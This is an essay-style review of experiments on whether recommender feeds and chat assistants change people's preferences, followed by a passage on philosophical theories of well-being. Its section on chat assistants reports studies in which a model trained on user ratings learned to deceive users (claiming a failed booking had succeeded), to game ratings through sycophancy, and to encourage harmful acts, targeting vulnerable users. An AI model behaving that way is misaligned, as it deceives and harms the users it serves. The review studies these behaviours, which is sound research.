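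Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it. They also compared how often people watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how often an average user would watch it without a recommendation. Only 6.8 per cent of the difference came from the general effect of making a title more prominent. Another 51.3 per cent arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them, and 41.9 per cent because those people also respond more strongly to a recommendation. They estimate that replacing the recommender with a list of the most popular titles would reduce the chance that a user watches anything on a given day by 12 per cent.

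The experiment confirms that position affects choice, but it does not show that taste stayed fixed. The split between taste and position is an assumption built into the model. The model also updates its estimate of a user's taste after each title watched, so a crime drama chosen for its position can later count as evidence of a taste for crime dramas. The published analysis did not test what people chose after the five weeks, when the home page returned to normal.

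### Feeds, feelings and political attitudes

The best-known experiment on social media feeds tested whether they affect users' emotions. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered the Facebook feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. They left out a share of friends' posts with positive words for some users and a share of those with negative words for others.

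Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, less than a thirtieth of the anchoring effect in the sitcom experiment. The study included enough users to detect a change this small. It measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. Someone surrounded by gloomy posts, for example, may hold back a cheerful one out of tact. The study did not test whether the change lasted beyond the week.

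*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) tested the effect of removing a whole platform. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then randomly chose who would be paid from the 61 per cent who asked for less than $102. Deactivation raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations and lowered an index of political polarisation by 0.16, but it also reduced people's knowledge of the news.

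This study did test for a change that outlasted the treatment. Several weeks after people were free to return, those who had deactivated were still using the Facebook app about a fifth less than the comparison group. They had apparently come to want it less, or had lost the habit. But deactivation removes friends' messages, groups and advertisements along with the ranked feed, so the result doesn't show the effect of the ranking alone.

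Research on the 2020 US election separated these influences better. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting users for three months to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Their samples included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The switched users spent much less time on both platforms, but their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

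Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the ranked feed but changed its contents. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), they cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users, again for three months. They detected no change in any of eight measures of political attitudes. In a third study from the same election, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks. The study had about 35,000 participants across the two platforms and also found effects on polarisation close to zero.

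These null results are informative because the samples were large enough to detect fairly small effects. But they don't show whether feeds shape political views in the first place. The participants had already used the platforms for years, and the experiments tested whether three months of a different feed, or six weeks without the platform, would undo any effects of that use.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly gave nearly 5,000 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on several current issues. Their policy priorities shifted by around 5 percentage points. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable shift. Neither switch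 significantly affected which party users identified with or how they felt about the other side.

The accounts people followed partly explain this. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so they still saw the activists' posts. Switching off a ranking therefore does not undo all its effects. The lasting change may be as much in the list of accounts as in the person, since someone who never gets round to unfollowing an activist will keep seeing the posts whether or not they still want them.

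In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's involvement. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people used the extension for ten days. It moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. Ten days is too short to show a lasting change of attitude.

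The results for YouTube look more like those from Facebook. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of the site that used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Some participants got politically balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones. The slant had limited effects on participants' policy views. The exposure was short, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of watching slanted videos every evening for a year.

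The studies also changed feeds in different ways. Removing like-minded sources on Facebook left plenty of political content from elsewhere, while the extension on X targeted hostile posts. A null result for one change to a feed is therefore weak evidence about the effect of another. In all of the studies, the measured changes in attitudes were small or absent over periods of days to months.

### When the recommender adapts as well

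In the experiments so far, researchers changed the feed and observed how people responded. A recommender that keeps learning also adjusts to what its users do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case where this adjustment seems to have reversed the effect of a public-health campaign.

One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

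About 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Yet the boosted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app during those night hours, and 2.18 per cent more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher, although the difference in total use had disappeared.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders helped the recommender serve tastes that users already had. The recommender ranks videos partly by how long it predicts a user will watch them. If it rarely shows someone celebrity videos, it collects little evidence that the person would enjoy them. On this account, the reminders showed celebrities to such users, who watched, and the recommender then adjusted their feeds.

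In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, and books a 2.4 per cent smaller share. The boost had ended by then, so the reminders were no longer taking up space in the feeds. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

It is harder to show that the users did not change. In almost every category, they became more likely to watch the videos the app recommended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of videos within each category, but the same pattern would appear if users had become keener on the app. The researchers note that time spent on live streams, which the ranking change did not apply to, stayed the same, but they accept that they cannot fully rule out this second explanation.

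A habit of staying up later could also explain an effect that starts at about 14 per cent and shrinks over two months. One piece of the supporting evidence is weak. Celebrity recommendations increased most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as one would expect if the recommender had the most left to learn about those users, but the differences between them and the users who already saw the most celebrity videos were not statistically significant.

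A cleaner test would show reminders to two groups and prevent the recommender from learning from one group's reactions. If night-time use rose equally in both, the cause would be the users rather than the recommender's learning. The study still shows that an intervention meant to change people can also change the system's data, and that a one-week trial would have missed most of what followed. Because the study did not measure sleep or well-being, we don't know whether the extra hours left users worse off.

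### Influence and the reason for it

There is a good deal of evidence that feeds change people's ratings and choices, mixed evidence that they change attitudes, and very little that they change lasting preferences. Such changes do not by themselves show that a system changes people because doing so raises its score, and the studies described here provide no direct evidence that any does.

This is mostly because of how the studies were designed. In the Facebook emotion experiment, researchers decided which posts to leave out, and in the anchoring experiments they made up or altered the predictions. The comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds test a company's own system, but any change they find could be a side effect. If X's ranking favours activists because users click on their posts, it will shift some users' opinions whether or not the shift leads to more clicks later. The sleep campaign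 comes closest, because the recommender adapted in ways that were associated with more viewing. But it appears to have adapted by learning what people would watch, and nothing in the data shows that it increased viewing by changing what they liked.

A recommender is more likely to find such a strategy if its training rewards later effects, and some deployed systems have been trained that way. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on YouTube of a method that estimates how a recommendation affects a user's longer-term engagement. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that was trained to shorten the time before users return to the Chinese app Kuaishou and was then put into service there.

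Both projects judged success by engagement or by users' return. A user may come back sooner because the videos suit them better or because the app has made them more dependent on it, and the return time can be the same either way. Companies seldom publish what reward their recommenders are trained to maximize or over what time horizon, so outsiders cannot tell how common such training is.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation suggests a direct test. A platform could train two recommenders on the same reward, one with a method that ignores any gain from changing users' interests. It would randomly assign users to one or the other for several months, then give everyone the same neutral menu and compare their choices. If users of the ordinary recommender had moved further towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, and that movement accounted for the recommender's higher score, the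 platform would have evidence that its system had learned to change people. Only platforms have the users and the access to training that this experiment requires.

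## Do chat assistants trained on ratings change the people who rate them?

Unlike a recommender, which picks from existing items, a chat assistant writes each answer for the person who asked. Within one conversation, it can agree with them, flatter them or talk them into something before they rate the answer. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If people rate agreement highly, training on their ratings should produce more of it. But the agreement may not change them, since someone can enjoy flattery for years without coming to want different things.

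### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests.

In each round, the latest version of the model talked with simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model. The conversations that pleased users most received a thumbs-up, and those that displeased them most received a thumbs-down. Training then made the model more likely to answer as it had in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to answer as it had in the thumbs-down ones. The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. The method relied on random variation in the model's answers and never suggested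 harmful ones. If a slightly more indulgent answer happened to earn a better rating, the next version became a little more indulgent.

The researchers used four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged in each within a few rounds:

- **Therapy talk.** Users strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked answers that supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical tips.
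- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a question revealed, however extreme.
- **Booking.** The model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to claim success, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
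- **Advice on actions.** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

These behaviours raise the rating in different ways. A false claim that a booking succeeded corrupts the reading, as the restaurant owner did by passing off farmed fish as wild, and the traveller's rating would fall sharply once they reached the airport. A smoker who enjoyed the cigarette, however, gives a sincere rating in a changed state of mind. In the earlier notation, the model has changed θ, and telling the smoker everything that happened would not necessarily lower the rating.

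| What the model learned | Why the rating rises | Does it depend on changing what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a failed booking succeeded | The user believes something false | No |
| Talk the user out of the trip | The user no longer wants what the model failed to provide | Yes |
| Encourage a first harmful act | The user enjoys the act and rates later answers more kindly | Yes |
| Support a harmful wish | The user gets the approval they already wanted | No |
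| Agree with any opinion | The user gets the agreement they already wanted | No |

Support and agreement could also strengthen the wish or opinion, but in those two settings the conversation ended after the simulated user rated a single reply. The advice setting needed two turns, because the encouragement came in one turn and the better ratings in the next. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

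### When only a few users are vulnerable

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer an honest reply. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users independent-minded and had them reward good advice, and gave the rest descriptions that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while advising the others properly. It also learned to target users when the descriptions differed in ways that did not mention gullibility.

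Suppose that 98 of 100 users like good advice, the other two like harmful encouragement, and each user gives one point for an answer they like. A model earns 98 points if it gives everyone good advice and 2 if it gives everyone encouragement. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can earn all 100 by giving each group what it likes. This adds only two points, but it doesn't lower the ratings from the other 98 users.

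Such a model is hard to catch with tests that average over many ordinary prompts. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a group of users of whom 2 per cent were vulnerable scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harm, but the researchers chose to include such users and decided how they would react. A real first-time smoker might cough and blame the assistant. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users plausibly do give such feedback, and that this is enough. Their argument also requires real vulnerable users to reveal their vulnerability in what they write, as the simulated users did in their descriptions. Similar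 behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, so it was not specific to one model.

### An update that its testers liked

Companies usually combine users' ratings with other training signals, which can limit the ratings' influence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that weakened this limit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

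The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report comparing the update with a version that lacked only the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

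Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company sided with the users and completed the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

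OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. As with clickbait, measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help if people tire of flattery, but not if months of praise make them like it more. The episode was too short to show which happens. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a rating-based signal can alter an assistant and that the altered assistant can pass a trial with real users, but it contains no measurements of whether those users changed.

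### Looking for changed people in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. To protect privacy, they used language models to classify and summarise the conversations.

The researchers call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Values here are lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences. In one example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest correctly believes that the forest is ecologically important. While talking to an assistant, they come under pressure they don't notice to put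 economic needs first, and this distorts their value judgement.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's authentic values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, they measured how far the user handed moral questions over to the assistant. Someone who occasionally asked for its opinion counted as a mild case, and someone who said they trusted only its ethical guidance counted as a severe one. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written.

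| What could be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those about software. In a typical severe case involving value judgements, a user repeatedly asked whether they or their partner was in the wrong, and the assistant called the partner toxic or manipulative. Such potential is weak evidence of change, because a user who wants a verdict and gets one may be no different afterwards.

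The zero for value judgements is also hard to interpret. The method detects distorted values mainly through regret or resentment that the user expresses in the same conversation. Someone who fully accepted their changed values would feel no regret, so the study would miss the change. Sharma and colleagues compare such people to those who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

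Users' ratings can also miss these distortions. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs were also rated above average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or made value judgements against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Training an assistant on these ratings alone would discourage influence that people notice and regret, but would do little to discourage influence they don't notice.

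The ratings applied to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated more cautious answers. They accept that the pattern might partly reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else. They also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so at least on these artificial prompts, the model's scores did not favor such answers as the users' ratings seemed to.

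### One conversation about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to test whether sycophantic answers change how people judge themselves. They first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members decide who was at fault. The members had blamed the writer in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

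Next, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers set up the assistant either to affirm the person's actions or to disapprove of them. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

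In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger than in the live chats. Some participants were told that the reply came from another person, others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI system trusted the source less and thought the reply was worse, but it influenced their sense of being right just as much.

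The design cannot show how much of the gap comes from sycophancy, because disapproval may have made one group doubt themselves while affirmation made the other more confident. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral answers as quiet approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one by having a second model remove the validating language from ordinary answers. Among 1,099 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, compared with the neutral one, did not make people blame the other party more or consider the other party's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that disapproval may account for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured.

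*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effects. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

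Rathje and colleagues also studied two parts of sycophancy separately, and found that the chatbots changed attitudes mostly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed them mostly for the validation. If people give higher ratings to chatbots they enjoy more, training would directly reward validation, and the change in attitudes would be largely a side effect. An assistant could then validate people and still give them both sides of the evidence, with little loss in ratings. This approach would not work for the simulated smoker, whose higher ratings depended on the change itself.

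Users can easily get one-sided evidence from an agreeable assistant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer. The assistant is likely to say yes, but it is also likely to say yes to a user who asks whether they are getting shorter. Two people with opposite hunches could therefore both become more confident.

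### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

A single conversation can change someone's judgement briefly, but measuring lasting effects requires longer studies. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

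By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral assistant, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them.

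The restaurant formula suggests one explanation for the drop in satisfaction. If satisfaction is quality minus expectation, friends can become less satisfying without behaving any worse, because an understanding assistant has raised expectations. The data fit this explanation, since people were less satisfied when the assistant came closer to making them feel as understood as their friends did. However, this is a correlation, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure. A related experiment with 592 people is also consistent with this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by a friend, relative or partner.

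If the assistant were making people easier to please, their ratings of it should have risen over the 12 conversations. People did feel increasingly understood, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. But helpfulness ratings and people's mood after each conversation did not rise over time. The sycophantic assistant scored higher from the start, which suggests that it mostly satisfied people's existing liking for agreement.

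Another 500 people, who tried all three styles without labels, also liked the sycophantic assistant, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with it. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

In all these experiments the researchers fixed the assistant's behaviour, so it could not learn from the participants' ratings. Like the studies of feeds, the experiments show that people respond to a system, but they do not show that a system has learned to exploit that response.

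### Advice that brings people closer together

Sycophantic advice does not always push people further in the direction they were already leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions drawn from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

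The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet among people who began with opposite leanings, those who used it ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

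Conlon and Schwardmann think that users allow for the bias. Praise from a friend who praises every business plan is not very informative, but the same friend's remark that the rent looks high is still useful. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. People converged less when the chatbot was more sycophantic, though they did not end up further apart than with no chat. People who used AI tools less than weekly also converged less, as one would expect if they had not yet learned to discount the chatbot's praise.

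These results are compatible with those on personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann compared getting advice from a chatbot with getting none, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared affirming responses with disapproving ones. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about their conduct in a quarrel, where they have more reason to want it to be true.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with 102 other models from 17 companies by sending them the opening messages from the experiment. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones. The comparison used only each model's first reply, so it could miss a model that gives in after a long argument. It also used a standard set of messages, which would not reveal a model that flatters only a few vulnerable users.

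Users' ratings may limit how sycophantic an assistant becomes. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and weaker evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again. Such ratings would discourage a company from adding more flattery to an already agreeable assistant. However, OpenAI's test users liked the GPT-4o update, and most people who discussed personal problems with Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants preferred the sycophantic one. Ratings may therefore reward more agreement in conversations about a marriage than in those about an investment, even when the same assistant handles both.

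## Is a person who has been made easier to please better off?

The diner whose expectation fell from 8 to 5 now sincerely enjoys a meal that used to disappoint. Whether the diner is better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call the question of *well-being*.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of what makes a life go well into three groups. Hedonists hold that the best life is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that others, such as deception, are bad for people even if they don't mind.

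### Three ways to judge the same meals

Suppose a diner's satisfaction with a meal is its quality minus the quality they expected. One kitchen always serves meals of quality 8 to a diner who expects 8, so satisfaction is always 0. A second kitchen always serves quality 6 to a diner who also expects 8 at first, but whose expectation falls by one point after each meal until it reaches 5. That diner's satisfaction is −2, −1, 0 and then +1 at every later meal. The two diners' total satisfaction is equal after six meals, and from the seventh the diner with the worse food is ahead. If satisfaction is the same thing as happiness, a hedonist has to accept that this diner ends up better off.

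The result depends on the diner's expectation staying below the quality of the food. If it settled at 6, later meals would bring 0 points, and the diner would never recover the 3 points lost while it was falling. Hedonists also count effects elsewhere in a person's life. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly, may suffer for it when her health fails, and the sycophantic assistant that Ibrahim and colleagues tested left people slightly less satisfied with their dealings with others. A hedonist can therefore object to many changes that raise a rating, but only because they cause unhappiness at another time or place.

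A desire theorist looks at whether people get what they want, which need not be what feels best. Parfit gives the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A desire can also go unfulfilled without the person noticing. On the version Parfit calls the Success Theory, all of a person's desires about their own life count, including the desire not to be deceived. The diner who enjoys farmed fish in the belief that it is a rare wild catch is then worse off in one respect, even if they never find out. But the diner whose expectations fell now wants less and gets it, so the change can look like a gain on this theory too.

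On an objective list theory, being made easier to please need not make a person better off. Parfit's examples of possible goods include developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty, and his possible evils include being manipulated. A diner who can no longer tell good cooking from bad has lost an ability, even if the meals are enjoyable. But the list is hard to defend to someone who sincerely doesn't care about what is on it. Parfit ends with a possible compromise, on which a good life combines valuable activities with a strong desire for them, and either has little or no value without the other. On that view, being content with poor food has little value, and so does eating fine food without enjoying it.

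### A strong desire and a steady supply

Adding up satisfied desires leads to a stranger result in another of Parfit's cases. Someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you have a lifetime's supply. The desire isn't pleasant, and it would become painful only if it went unmet for an hour, which never happens. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

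Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you can then satisfy the craving every day. Most people would rather not become addicted, and would regret it afterwards. But what Parfit calls a *summative* theory adds up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the unsatisfied ones, each weighted by its strength. If the satisfied craving counts as +50 each day and the frustrated wish to be free of the drug counts as −5, each day adds 45 points to your life. On this theory, the injection made you better off. So would an app that gave you a strong urge to check it each morning and always had something new to show.

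Parfit objects to ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have, because this would also exclude the desire to escape from severe pain. People in agony would prefer not to have that desire, yet ignoring it would imply that agony is not bad for them.

Parfit's own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, once addicted, you would prefer to stop. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed those preferences. The addiction therefore doesn't benefit you.

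Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts both Parfit's solution and his case. A single injection is also part of your life, and you can consider it as a whole, so it is unclear why wanting it isn't a global preference. It is also hard to imagine strongly wanting something, knowing it is happening, still wanting it as it happens, and feeling no pleasure. Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which people enjoy an experience to the extent that they want it while having it, seems to rule this out.

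Heathwood argues that if the injections are pleasant and harmless, they are like a morning coffee that a friend has taught you to crave. You still wish you weren't addicted, but someone with a strict religious upbringing might likewise disapprove of an innocent pleasure they enjoy. That person would be best off losing the disapproval. If they can't, they are better off keeping the pleasure and putting up with the disapproval.

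The comparison with coffee is convincing for cravings that people enjoy satisfying. But Heathwood accepts that wanting and pleasure go together in only one sense of "desire", so people could satisfy some urges without enjoying it. Habitual use of an app may sometimes be like this. When Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts, the users became slightly happier, even though they had been free to leave all along.

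### When the drug changes the global preference too

Parfit's solution works because you reject the addiction both before and after it begins. Suppose the syringe also contains a second drug that makes you glad to be an addict. Your global preference is then against the addiction if you escape the injection and in favour of it if you don't.

Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this kind. You can stay at home and read *King Lear* or go to a party, and whichever you choose, you will be glad you did. Being glad you read doesn't show that reading gave you the better evening, since you would also have been glad you went to the party. Parfit therefore compares the strength of the two preferences. If you would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading is better for you.

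By this comparison, you are better off addicted to the second drug whenever it makes you glad enough. Global preferences protect people from cravings they reject, but not from a change that also alters how they judge their lives. A system rewarded for approval could gain from either kind of change, and people would complain less about the second.

Heathwood tests the same point with a larger change. A billionaire offers you a permanent new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. A pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop you missing your old life, which was good but sometimes frustrating. In the new life, you will get far more of what you then want. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a similar pill and adds that the person's beliefs about the new life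 are all accurate, so deception can't explain what is wrong with it.

Heathwood would refuse the pill, but he thinks the new life would be better for the person who took it. Refusing needn't be irrational, because people can reasonably care about things other than their own well-being. This keeps the theory consistent, but the theory still implies that someone who forced the pill on you would make you better off.

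The alternative is to judge every possible life by the desires you actually have. That supports refusing the pill, but it gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine might love it after one meal, and it would be odd to say that their usual dull dinner was better for them. Under this rule, the answer also depends on whether you have taken the pill. If you refuse it, the new life would have been worse for you, but if you take it, your new desires become your actual ones and the new life was better all along. A company that applied this rule after changing its users would always find that it had improved their lives.

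### The fox and the grapes

People also change their own wants to fit their circumstances. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the term *adaptive preference* for a desire that has adjusted to what is available. The fox is also mistaken about the grapes, so a fox that simply stopped liking grapes would be a slightly better example.

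The title chapter, *Sour grapes*, reissued in 2016, begins with a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, a fox that thinks the grapes are sour is no worse off without them. But the fox thinks so only because it expects not to get them, so its preference can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it. The restaurant owner's reasoning would be circular in the same way if it used the diner's satisfaction to justify serving mediocre food.

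Elster has two objections to relying on such preferences. If people's wants could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would not help in choosing one. It also seems plain that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well it copes without them.

Elster does not consider every adjustment suspect. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately try to want only what is available, which Elster calls *character planning*. The Stoic acts on a preference about what to want, whereas the fox in the sour grapes fable is unaware of the drive that changes its preferences.

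In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds it hard to say exactly how the fox's change differs from the Stoic's. Both changes presumably have causes, so that can't be the difference. The changes that make people hungry or sleepy are unconscious, so being unconscious can't be what sets the fox's change apart either. And a preference about one's own preferences isn't always a sign of independence. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman wants to have only obedient desires and unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes.

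Colburn argues that adaptive preferences come from *covert* influence, which works only if the person doesn't know the true explanation of the change. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if it knew that it believed this only because they were out of reach. The diner's case fits this definition less clearly, because a diner could learn that months of poor dinners had lowered their expectations and still enjoy tonight's meal.

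Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. Defenders of adaptive preferences in general point out how common they are. People come to love the food they grew up with, and choose careers from those open to them. The defenders argue that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the way to pick out the bad ones is to ask whether the person stands by them on reflection.

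This test needs an account of what counts as reflection. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, but if a moment's thought were enough, someone might endorse almost anything. The test also has the same weakness as Parfit's global preferences, because a system that changes what people want may also change what they endorse on reflection.

### Contentment in hard circumstances

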